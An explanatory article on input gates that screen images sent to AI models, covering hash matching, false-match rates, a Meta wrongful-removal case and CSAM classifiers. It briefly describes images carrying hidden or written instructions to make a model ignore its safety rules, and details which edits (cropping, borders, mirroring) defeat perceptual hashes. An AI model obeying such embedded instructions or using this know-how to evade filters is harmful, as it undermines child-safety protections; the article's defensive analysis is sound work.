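# Lessons from industrial image moderation for screening the images people give to AI models

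## What does a check on images sent to an AI model have to decide?

Image moderation means checking the pictures that people upload to an online service and acting on the ones that break the law or the service's rules. Large platforms have used software for most of this work for about fifteen years because they receive too many uploads for people to check. Users post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, and Meta has only thousands of reviewers.

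A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text or, in some products, in images. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one example. People send it photos of homework, rashes and street signs. A few people send photos of abused children, or a portrait of a colleague with a request for a nude version. The operator therefore has a reason to install an input gate, a check on what a user sends that runs before the model answers. Platforms have already built most of the parts for such a gate, but whether those parts suit the new job depends on what the gate has to decide.

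### One photo on a platform

Suppose a man cuts his hand in the kitchen and posts a close-up of the wound on Facebook. The platform's software first checks whether the photo is a known image, one already on a list. It computes a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image, and compares it with a hash list, a shared collection of fingerprints of confirmed images. The most important lists cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries, and come from bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Platforms also match images against posts they have already judged. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes automatic action on any post that is identical or very close to an earlier violating one,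 which helps most with memes and viral hoaxes. The photo of the cut hand is a novel image, one that no list contains, so it passes this check.

The next step is a classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to belong to a category such as nudity or graphic violence. A photo of a bleeding hand might well get a middling score for gore. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the classifier's prediction to choose an action, such as deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to a human reviewer. Most of Meta's removals happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post.

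An unclear case like the cut hand may go to a human reviewer. Reviewers can decide some cases at a glance. Meta's *How review teams work* gives adult nudity as an example of an easy decision and bullying as an example of a hard one, since an insult between friends may be a joke. Hard posts go to reviewers who know the language and the subject, and those reviewers can escalate them to policy specialists. Meta now puts the potentially most harmful posts first in the queue because it found that reviewers were spending too much time on mild or plainly harmless ones. Each human decision settles one post and also gives the classifier another example to learn from.

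If the reviewer removes the photo, the man can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes between users and platforms, describes an appeal as the last step in Facebook's process. Had the photo shown child abuse, the last step would have been a report to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists what a service needs after a detector flags content: trained reviewers, a record of each decision and a reliable channel for reports. ROOST, which gives away open-source safety tools, argues that many small developers have had none of these.

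### The same photo in a chat with a model

Now the man sends his photo to ChatGPT and asks whether the cut needs stitches. The first steps would be familiar to anyone who has worked at a platform. OpenAI said in its EU transparency report for 2024 that it compares every image and video users upload to its consumer services with a database of hashes of known CSAM, and also runs classifiers from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety software. When a classifier flags a file, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a human moderator reviews it. If the moderator finds it illegal, OpenAI permanently deletes it and reports it to NCMEC. If not, OpenAI judges it under its ordinary usage policies. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), a person gets involved only after a flag. The photo of the cut hand should trigger neither the hash check nor the classifiers,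 and the model answers.

Products that make or edit pictures have further checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three. First, a language model examines the request and refuses it if it breaks policy. Next, a guard model (a separate model that judges whether another model's input or output breaks a policy) checks all the text and images going into the generator, including whether they combine to make a malicious edit. The guard model then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The operator of an assistant can therefore examine the upload, the request and the answer, which is an advantage over a platform that has only the post.

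The early steps are similar, but their purpose differs. A platform's checks mainly protect people other than the uploader. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that abuse images revictimise the children in them each time someone sees them, so a filter on uploads prevents harm by stopping the spread. A rule against gore protects people who did not ask to see it. Neither reason applies when a man shows a model his own hand. When a private upload does lead to harm, much of the harm comes from what the model does next. OpenAI has seen users upload CSAM and ask for detailed descriptions of it, and in those cases the match or classifier flag is used to stop the model from complying.

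In a letter to US senators, OpenAI described using Safer, Thorn's detection software, to find and report illegal uploads, just as a social media platform would. So OpenAI seems only half right when it writes in the same letter that it "is not a social media platform" and that its tools against abusive content are unique to developers of generative AI.

The two cases differ more sharply in timing. If Facebook leaves a bad post up for a day, it can still take the post down and spare everyone who would have seen it later. A model's answer arrives within seconds, and the operator cannot take it back once the user has read or copied it. Software can check images that quickly. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Human reviewers mostly can't work that fast. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* gives a target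 of 10 business days for reviewing reports, appeals and complaints, which is too long for a man asking whether his bleeding hand needs stitches.

Then there is privacy. Strangers on Facebook report posts that the software missed. A conversation with an assistant usually has no bystanders, so an image that gets past the gate will probably stay unnoticed unless the operator's own later monitoring picks it up. (Parts of ChatGPT do work like a platform. Users can share a link to a conversation or publish a customised version of the assistant in a store, and OpenAI can disable the link or delist the product, much as Facebook removes a post.)

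### Four kinds of image

The gate meets four kinds of image, and they call for different evidence.

Some images, mainly CSAM, are illegal to possess. The image alone is reason enough to reject it, whatever the user typed with it, and the operator faces a legal problem as soon as the file reaches its servers. A general moderation tool may not help. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's free Moderation API does not replace dedicated CSAM detection, and that its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. For images, the guide recommends hash matching to detect known material and specialised classifiers to detect novel material. The law also makes these defences hard to test. OpenAI notes that nobody in the United States may test an AI model with CSAM, even if it is simulated.

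Other images are legal but in themselves break the operator's rules, such as pornography on a service that bans it. The operator sets these rules, and a rule that suits a platform may not suit an assistant. Facebook has reason to limit close-ups of wounds because other users will see them as they scroll, but an assistant that refused all such images would fail the people who most need an answer about a wound.

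Some images are harmless until a user combines them with a request. An ordinary portrait of a colleague breaks no rule, but a user can abuse it by asking for a nude version. Inspecting the portrait alone would not reveal the user's request, so OpenAI's image generator checks the picture and prompt together.

Last, an image can carry text or signals meant to steer the model, such as a photo of written instructions to ignore the safety rules, or a pattern of pixels too faint for a person to notice. On Facebook the photo would only be something for people to look at, but an AI model might follow the instructions. There are few public figures on how well operators catch such images. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 puts "jailbreak attempts" (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and "image-based requests" into a leftover category with religious satire and compromising depictions of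 real people. In OpenAI's test with deliberately adversarial prompts, 1.64% of the prompts in that category still produced a violating picture that the checks let through. The card doesn't specify how many of those cases involved attempts to steer the model.

Platforms built their moderation tools for images that are illegal or that break the rules in themselves. A hash list contains images that someone has already judged unacceptable, and a classifier scores the image, so both work best when the image alone is enough to decide. Platforms also have to judge context. Meta gives the example of two nearly identical screenshots of a headline, one false and the other accurate because two words differ, and admits that such pairs are hard for software to tell apart but fairly easy for people. Meta usually sends cases with difficult context to a person, but a check that has to answer in seconds can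 seldom do that.

### What the operator can do

After judging an image, the operator chooses from a short list of actions that differ greatly in severity and in how easily the operator can undo them.

| Action | Effect on the user | Can the operator undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Gets the full reply | No, once the user has read it |
| Refuse | Gets no help with this request, but can try again | Yes, at once |
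| Warn | Learns of the rule and of the penalties for breaking it | Mostly, though the violation may count towards a later penalty |
| Hold for review | Waits while a person looks | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Close the account | Loses access to the service | Yes, after a successful appeal |
| Report to authorities | May face a police investigation | Hardly |

Answering belongs on the list of possible decisions because the check lets the model answer nearly every image, and because a wrong decision to answer is about as hard to undo as a wrong decision to report.

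Operators combine these actions. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's past violations as factors in the choice. An automated system keeps each account's history and warns users when their accounts may be at risk. In November 2026 OpenAI added a warning in ChatGPT for people who try to find child abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning directs them to help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeat violations can lead to longer restrictions, then closure of the account or a report to the authorities. For users who upload such material, OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to ban the account immediately and report the user.

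A user can appeal against the closure of an account, and OpenAI restores access if a human reviewer upholds the appeal. A report to NCMEC is much harder to take back. It may contain information about the user and the child as well as the image, and NCMEC reviews it and sends it on to law enforcement, as OpenAI explained in its child-safety report for early 2025. OpenAI filed 947 such reports in the first half of 2024 and, according to its *Trust & transparency*, 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also reports text requests for child sexual abuse material and may file several reports about one user or file, so these figures don't show how many illegal images were uploaded. ROOST adds that such figures reflect how hard companies look for abuse and are a poor measure of how much there is.

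### Counting the errors

Every action except a blanket refusal depends on a guess about the image, which can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless image that the system flags, and a false negative is a violating image that it misses. Four more terms describe how often these errors happen. To illustrate them, suppose the system checks 10,000 images and flags 150.

| | Really violates the rule | Harmless | Total |
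| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 70 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,830 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all images sent that violate the rule. Here it is 100 in 10,000, or 1%, though it would probably be far lower on a real service. Precision is the share of flagged images that violate the rule, here 80 of 150, or 53%. Recall is the share of violating images that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

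The threshold is the score, or for a hash match the distance between two fingerprints, at which the system acts. The operator sets it, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter threshold leaves only 60 flagged images, 55 of them rightly flagged. Precision rises to 92% and recall falls to 55%. Precision also depends on the base rate, so a figure from a test set may not hold for real traffic.

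OpenAI estimated that the CSAM classifier it released in November 2026 would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive images, which would nearly double precision and keep recall about the same. An early partner, fal, reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. This figure measures precision, not how many abusive images scored too low to count as high-confidence. Another early partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is its recall for that type of material.

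Recall is the harder of the two to measure on live traffic, because someone has to search for violations among the images the system let through. Some published figures can be mistaken for recall. Meta states that, for most types of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. That percentage covers only content Meta acted on, so it leaves out violating posts that neither the software nor any user noticed.

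## How does matching against known images work, and what does it miss?

To find copies of known CSAM, companies share hashes of the images. A hash is a short string of bits that software computes from a file. Two companies can compare hashes to learn that they hold the same picture without either of them sending it. Comparing uploads with the original pictures would mean storing illegal images and passing them between companies.

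The most common kind of hash, a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, can't match an altered copy of an image to the original. It is computed from the file's raw bytes, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, explains that designers want this "avalanche effect" because it stops anyone from learning about the input by studying the hash. But it also means that brightening a single pixel and saving the photo again produces a hash with no resemblance to the old one.

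Images often change without anyone intending it. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested image matching for the Australian Federal Police. They note that abuse images pick up watermarks, text and new file formats as people share them, sometimes only because a service converts the files. When software fails to recognise a copy, an investigator has to look at it. Dalins and colleagues conservatively estimate that Australian police alone make hundreds of thousands of these repeat viewings a year.

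### From a photo to 256 bits

A perceptual hash starts from the picture as it appears on a screen and throws away most of the detail. The easiest one to follow is PDQ, whose code became public with Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). According to pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for an independent version of the code, the software goes through these steps:

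1. Shrink the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to greyscale.
3. Blur it and shrink it again, to 64 × 64 pixels.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine texture. Keep a 16 × 16 block of numbers that give the strength of the broad patterns.
5. Find the median of those 256 numbers. Write a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

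Compressing the photo of the cut hand from the previous section mostly removes fine texture, which steps 3 and 4 discard anyway. Turning the photo black and white changes little because step 2 does the same. Raising the contrast scales up all 256 numbers by roughly the same factor, so mostly the same half stays above the median.

PDQ also gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, which is low when the picture has few features. Meta recommends discarding any hash that scores 49 or less. A photo of fog or a blank wall would therefore have no usable hash.

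PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, is older and more widely used than PDQ. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieces together how it probably works. The software converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 × 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it records four numbers that measure how strongly the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically. This makes 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits. Unlike PDQ, which describes the broad patterns of the whole picture, PhotoDNA describes the edges in each part of it.

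Both hashes take little computation. Dalins and colleagues ran PDQ on an ordinary laptop, and it processed most files within about 0.08 seconds, which is fast enough even for an assistant that has to answer within seconds.

### How close is close enough?

Software compares two PDQ hashes by counting the positions at which their bits differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, the strings 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third position, so their distance is 1.

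If every bit were a fair coin flip, two 256-bit hashes would differ in 256 × ½ = 128 positions on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. Meta recommends treating two images as a match when their hashes differ in 31 or fewer positions. This threshold is about 12 standard deviations below the average, and two random hashes would be that close only about once in 10³⁷ comparisons.

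(Dalins and colleagues give the limit as 30, but this hardly matters. Because step 5 splits the numbers at the median, a good hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros, and two such strings always differ in an even number of places.)

PhotoDNA needs a different measure because its hash consists of numbers rather than yes-or-no bits. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. A PhotoDNA distance of 150 therefore can't be compared with a PDQ distance of 150. Microsoft hasn't disclosed its threshold, so outside researchers have had to work out a sensible one, and most test values between 150 and 175.

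### Which copies get through

In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) edited 250,000 Flickr photos in seven ways and measured how many bits of each photo's PDQ hash changed. The table gives their averages.

| Edit | Average distance from the original |
| --- | --- |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
| Windows thumbnail, 96 × 96 pixels | 18 |
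| Small watermark in a corner | 26 |
| Cropping 5% off each side | 83 |
| Black border, 30 pixels wide | 101 |
| Mirror image | 127 |

With a distance limit of 31, PDQ recognises nearly all compressed and resized copies. It also recognises most watermarked copies, although their distances vary enough that many exceed the limit. It misses nearly all cropped or bordered copies. Mirrored copies are, on average, about as far from the original as an unrelated photo, even though a person would see at once that the two pictures are the same.

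The Australian test gave similar results on real material, using 225,887 images that police had reviewed and classed as child exploitation material. PDQ still matched 99.96% of the images after a change of file format, but it missed just over half when an opaque police logo, a quarter as long as the image's shorter side, was added. Cropping away less than 5% of an image or rotating it by more than about 5 degrees was also enough to prevent a match.

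Steinebach found that PhotoDNA copes with cropping less well than its reputation suggests. He shrank 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses to 400 pixels on the long side and cropped them from the top left corner. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA recognised 98.7% of the copies missing one row and one column of pixels, 16% of those missing nine of each, and none of those missing nineteen of each. It handled compression well, matching about 99% of even the heavily compressed copies.

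PDQ can deal with mirroring by producing eight hashes for each image, one for every combination of quarter turns and reflections. According to Steinebach, Microsoft announced a similar update to PhotoDNA in 2023. But eight hashes mean more comparisons and more chances of a false match, and they help little with cropping. Dalins and colleagues found that for cropped copies, the closest of the eight hashes was about 57 bits from the original on average, so the operator would have to raise the limit to nearly 60 to catch a typical one.

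People who ask a model about a picture presumably often crop it to the part they are asking about, or send a screenshot with a border around it. Perceptual hashes handle these changes worst, so matching can fail even when no one is trying to evade it.

### How often do two different images match?

The opposite error is a false match, when two different pictures have hashes within the threshold. The number to expect is:

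expected false matches = uploads × list size × chance per pair

A service that checks 100 million images a day against a list of 10 million hashes makes 10¹⁵ comparisons a day. If the chance of a false match is 10⁻¹⁶ for each pair, the service should expect one false match every ten days. A list of that size is realistic. Steinebach cites 300,000 images for the Internet Watch Foundation and 29 million hashes for Thorn's Safer, although the second figure mixes images with videos and perceptual hashes with cryptographic ones.

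The 10⁻¹⁶, however, is only an assumption, and the result depends entirely on it. At 10⁻¹³, the same service would get 100 false matches a day. The formula doesn't require the comparisons to be independent, but it does require the average rate across the images people actually upload and the images actually on the list, and that average is very hard to measure.

For most pairs of photos, coin flips are an excellent model of how many bits differ between the two hashes. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photos and found that PDQ hashes differed in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2. But false matches come from the rare pairs that differ by far less than average, and for those the model is inaccurate. The closest pair differed in only 10 bits, though it was probably two versions of one photo, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact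 duplicate files. In another 12.5 million pairs, all of compressed photos, the closest differed in 64 bits. That is well outside the match limit, but it is eight standard deviations below the average, and coin flips would almost never produce such a pair in a sample of that size.

The reason is that photographs resemble one another. Portraits tend to have a head in the middle and a plain background, so a hash that records broad areas of light and dark will give many of them similar bits. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were more often 1 or more often 0 across the abuse images they studied, and suspected that shared composition was the cause. The bias weakened when they mixed in lawful pornography and general photos. In McKeown and Buchanan's data, adding the same black border to unrelated photos lowered the average distance between their hashes from 128 to about 123.

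Measurements seem to disagree on how much this matters in practice. Steinebach tested PhotoDNA in normal use, without deliberate attacks, and found no false matches at thresholds of 150 to 175. None of his 2,000 cheerleader photos matched another. He then compared 600 random photos with a collection of 160,000. The closest pair were a colour and a black-and-white version of the same picture, and the next closest, at a distance of 221, were two shots from one series. He considers 150 to 175 a good compromise but warns that a service checking billions of images might need a lower threshold. He also doubts the claim, which he attributes to NCMEC, that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is below one in a trillion, and suspects that it rests partly on mathematical assumptions.

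*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, KU Leuven, Belgium, 2026) reports false matches. The researchers hashed 202,599 celebrity portraits and an equally large set of pictures without people, then looked for different images that matched. They used no knowledge of the hash functions' design and didn't alter any picture to force a match. The pictures without people produced no false matches. Among the portraits, PhotoDNA falsely matched one pair at a threshold of 150 and 32 pairs at 175.

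Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel got a worse result for NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple designed in 2021 to find CSAM in iCloud photos and then shelved after protests over privacy. Twelve pairs of different portraits had the same hash, and the first pair turned up after about 2¹⁶ images, or roughly 65,000. If the 96 bits were random and independent, it should have taken about 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion. When they blurred the portraits heavily, the number of false matches rose to 270. They showed that this happens because the bits are less random for portraits. For pictures without people, every bit was 1 in between 35% and 65% of images, which is close to chance. For portraits, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and many bits could be partly predicted from others. They estimate that for faces, NeuralHash is only as good as an ideal 31-bit hash. Apple reproduced all of these results.

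The two studies of PhotoDNA conflict less than it seems. Steinebach compared roughly 100 million pairs and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel about 20 billion. At the rate they found for a threshold of 175, a test of Steinebach's size would produce a false match only about one time in six, even if all his photos had been portraits. Putting their results into the formula gives an idea of what is at stake:

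| Assumption | Chance per pair | False matches a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDQ hashes are coin flips, limit 31 | 10⁻³⁷ | Practically none |
| The illustrative figure | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.1 |
| All images are celebrity portraits, PhotoDNA at 150 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50,000 |
| All images are celebrity portraits, PhotoDNA at 175 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 million |

The last two rows don't represent any real service, because users also upload receipts and sunsets, and the list doesn't consist of frontal portraits. The figure for a threshold of 150 is also based on a single pair. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that their portraits are a narrow sample. They asked for access to real CSAM data but hadn't received it when they submitted the paper. Still, nobody has shown that 10⁻¹⁶ is right. To see even one false match at that rate, a tester would have to compare about 140 million images with one another. The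 rate is probably much too optimistic for photos of faces, which are among the most common photos on a phone.

A widely quoted figure comes from the European Commission, which told the EU's Parliament and Council in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this to a 2019 report by Farid, which didn't explain how he had arrived at it. At that rate, the service in the example would see one false match every 500 days if the rate is per upload, but 20,000 a day if it is per pair of images compared. Requirements written by Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid in 2008 referred to misclassifying an image, which suggests the rate is per upload. Measured that way, PhotoDNA did badly on the portraits. At a threshold of 150, about one in 100,000 matched a different portrait in a collection of only 200,000.

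Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also report that PhotoDNA missed 24% of the similar pairs in their portraits at a threshold of 150, and 18% at 175, while Steinebach found that it missed about 1% of compressed copies. The two studies seem to be counting different things, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's similar pairs included separate shots in almost the same pose, which a system for finding copies isn't required to match. Steinebach's figure is the better guide to compressed copies, but the higher figures suggest that PhotoDNA may well miss a near-identical photo from the same series.

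Apple's engineers said that, to guard against false matches, the system would flag an account only after about 30 matching images, and people would check the images before any report. That threshold makes sense for deciding whether to report someone, but an input gate can't use it to decide whether to answer, because the first 29 or so images would get through. The gate can refuse on a single match, since the user loses little if the match is false, and a person can check the image before any report.

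### Who decides what is on the list

The formula counts only accidents of the hash. It takes for granted that every image on the list belongs there.

Companies have to take the entries on the CSAM lists largely on trust, because they receive each picture's hash, a string of bits, and couldn't lawfully collect the picture itself just to check the list. For terrorist material, an industry body called the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, to which Meta belongs, runs a shared database. Facebook said in 2019 that it removes the terrorist propaganda it finds and then hashes it.

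Meta keeps its own lists of images it has already judged, called "Media Matching Service banks", each covering one policy or part of a policy. Reviewers send suitable images to a bank, and the software then acts on every copy. Depending on the bank, it may delete the copy, put a warning screen over it, or leave it alone because the image is harmless. The software can check only new uploads against a bank, or search everything already on the platform. In a public comment, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, pointed out that Meta had published little about these banks and that it was unclear whether they also contained the hashes from the shared terrorism database (CDT, 2022).

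The software works the same way whatever the list contains. Steinebach warns that anyone who controls a system for finding CSAM could use it for another purpose by replacing the list. If an image is added to the list by mistake, the software also treats every copy of it as a violation.

### The Colombian police cartoon

One such mistake reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them. The Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) documents the case in unusual detail.

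In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. The cartoon resembled the crest of the national police. Three figures in uniform held batons over their heads and seemed to be kicking and beating a fourth, who lay on the ground with blood beneath his head. The text included the force's name and the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

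A comment containing a cartoon had been up for 16 months when Meta's software removed it in January 2022. The cartoon matched an entry in a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, where a reviewer had put it by mistake. Before its removal, the comment had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it.

The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but now said the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence, rather than the one on dangerous organisations. Meta looked again only when the Oversight Board took up the case, and concluded that the cartoon had broken neither rule. It restored the comment about a month after removing it.

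The software also removed other copies of the cartoon, and users appealed against 215 of those removals. Meta's reviewers upheld 210 of the appeals (98%), but the software kept removing the cartoon because a successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the bank.

Meta had two safeguards. The first required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank, so either both made the same mistake or the rule failed. The second was a system that looked for images in the bank with many successful appeals. It alerted Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but nobody had acted on the alert when the Board contacted Meta a month later. After the Board chose the case, Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties it had imposed on the accounts.

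It's not possible to say how many people the mistake affected. Meta checked the total number of removals for the Board but barred it from publishing the figure, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The 215 appeals are a minimum, since many people never appeal. They also don't show how common such mistakes are, because they come from a single case that the Board chose because it was interesting. Meta may not have known how common they were either, since the Board found that it didn't measure the accuracy of its banks for each policy.

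The Board asked Meta to re-examine listed images that attract many successful appeals, to set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta agreed in part to the re-examination and said it would work towards the time limit. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals until someone has reviewed it again. Some teams already had this, and Meta expected more to adopt it. Some established banks identify images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for single banks would confuse people because later steps may correct an earlier error.

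That argument is weak here because the later step was the appeal, which upheld the removal for a different wrong reason. The circuit breaker seems a much better answer. A limit of, say, ten successful appeals would have spared Meta the other 200.

The hash worked correctly in this case, because the removed posts were copies of the listed image. But a wrong entry can cause far more wrongful blocks than the false matches in the formula. If a popular cartoon is on the list by mistake and one upload in a million is a copy of it, the service with 100 million uploads a day will wrongly block 100 images a day. At 10⁻¹⁶ per pair, accidental matches would take nearly three years to cause 100 wrongful blocks.

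An operator could easily copy this method for an AI assistant but lose the safeguard of appeals. Meta learned of its mistake from appeals, which people file when they notice that their post is gone. Someone whose upload is refused by a chatbot may just rephrase the question or try another picture. An operator that keeps its own list of banned images would therefore need another way to find bad entries, such as reviewing any entry that suddenly matches uploads from many unrelated accounts. The problem is probably smaller for CSAM, because a harmless picture on a CSAM list is less likely to be one that thousands of people share. But each wrong match there can bring an innocent person to the attention of the police.

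### Known images sent to a model

Does a list built for platforms find anything when the images go to a model? The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because it separates its reports by method. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, or 84%. A classifier for novel CSAM accounted for 2,018, or 13%, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to a child. (These add up to 14,825. Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254.)

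People upload known abuse images to an AI model, so lists of those images are useful there too. Matching uploads against the lists, a technique from 2009, led to six times as many reports as the classifier did.

The earlier figures are much lower, but they are hard to compare.

| Period | Anthropic's count | Unit | Detection methods named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
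| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash matching and classifiers |

The first two rows, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its successor of January 2026, use the same unit and show an eightfold rise. Some of that rise may come from the classifiers, which Anthropic mentions only from the second period on. The figure for 2026 is about three times the previous one, but it counts reports instead of pieces of content. The number of images may have more than tripled, since one report can contain several, or it may have grown by less, if several reports can concern the same file, as at OpenAI. Anthropic's enforcement in general also expanded over the same time, from 1.45 million banned accounts to 11.4 million, so part of the rise may only reflect more users or a more thorough search.

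Most of the abuse material people send to Claude may already be on a list, but the 84% isn't enough to show that, because known images are also the easiest to find. If the classifier flags only the clearest cases, or misses many novel images, then novel images will make up a small share of the reports no matter how many of them people upload.

Most importantly, the counts leave out whatever got through, as do Meta's figures on the content it acts on. Assuming for simplicity that each of the 12,614 hash reports stands for one image, matching missed about 1,400 known images in those six months if it catches 90% of those that users upload, and 12,614 if it catches half. Anthropic would have published the same figure in either case. Someone who may lawfully hold the material could narrow down the catch rate by editing listed images the way users do and counting how many still match, as the Australian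 police did with PDQ in 2019.

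## How well do classifiers recognise harmful images that are on no list?

Hash matching finds copies of known images, so it can't recognise a harmful photo that someone took this morning. To screen new images, an input gate needs a classifier that judges an image by its content.

Generative AI makes this need more pressing. Suppose people upload each abuse image k times on average, and each image goes on a hash list straight after its first upload. Even a hash that never failed could then match only 1 − 1/k of all uploads. That is 90% if each image turns up ten times, 50% if twice, and nothing if once. Photos that have circulated for years have a high k, but someone with an image generator can make a hundred different pictures in an evening and never share any, which pushes k towards 1. Real lists catch a smaller share than this, because somebody has to notice and confirm an image before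 adding its hash.

Besides AI, ROOST names two other sources of new material: sextortion, in which an offender blackmails someone with sexual pictures, and sadistic online exploitation. Lists do help once AI-generated images start to circulate, and NCMEC offers a separate list for them, according to OpenAI's guide for developers.

### From labelled pictures to a score

Engineers build a classifier by training a neural network on many labelled images. The network converts each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that describe its content, then converts the embedding into a raw score for each category. Training software compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts the network slightly so that the correct category would score higher next time. After many passes through the examples, images with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, even if their hashes are far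 apart. The engineers then test the network on held-out images, which they did not use for training.

Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial tool, describes a typical arrangement. Hive first looks for a hash match and sends images without one to its classifier. The software computes an embedding of the image, permanently deletes the image, and gives the embedding scores that sum to 1 across three classes: pornography without children, CSAM, and everything else.

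Such scores usually come from the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. If the raw scores are 2 for pornography, 3 for CSAM and −1 for everything else, the powers are 7.39, 20.09 and 0.37, and the final scores are 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01.

The chance that the image is CSAM depends on how common CSAM is among the images the service receives, which the classifier doesn't measure, so the 0.72 can't be read as a 72% chance. The scores also sum to 1 for any picture. If the training set contained no close-ups of skin diseases, the software will still divide the score for such a photo among the same three classes, and may give one of them a very high score.

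OpenAI's free moderation model gives a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of its categories, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Google's Content Safety API instead assigns each file a priority for human review. A priority works well when people review the files, but an input gate would have to turn it into a decision without them.

### Confirmed abuse images or a proxy

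Collecting CSAM to train a classifier is a crime for almost everyone, whereas collecting examples for most other categories is tedious but legal. A company without lawful access to confirmed images can try combining a nudity detector with an age estimator as a proxy. Both are trained on lawful pictures, and the company flags an image when the detector finds a naked person and the estimator puts that person under 18.

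The proxy works only when both the nudity detector and the age estimator are right. If the detector catches 90% of relevant images and the estimator catches 80%, and their errors are independent, together they catch only 72%. Some abuse images show no nudity, and some show no face to estimate an age from. An age estimator that is typically off by three years can't reliably tell a 16-year-old from a 19-year-old. The proxy will also wrongly flag photos of a toddler in the bath or of a rash that a parent wants to show a doctor, because these photos do show a naked child.

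A classifier trained on confirmed abuse images can detect things the proxy misses, such as a pose or what an adult in the picture is doing. Because it learns from past cases, it will probably do worse on kinds of abuse, picture styles and groups of children that were rare in the training set. It also needs harmless pictures of children to train on so that it can tell abuse from a family photo, and families have good reasons not to share those pictures.

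### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

Until recently there was almost no public evidence on how well directly trained classifiers work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that platforms relied on fewer than a handful of them, all opaque. They think developers disclosed little partly for fear of criticism and legal liability, since any accurate figure shows that the tool misses some children.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new CSAM image classifier. A model card is a document in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model, and its limitations. ROOST calls this one the first for any CSAM classifier.

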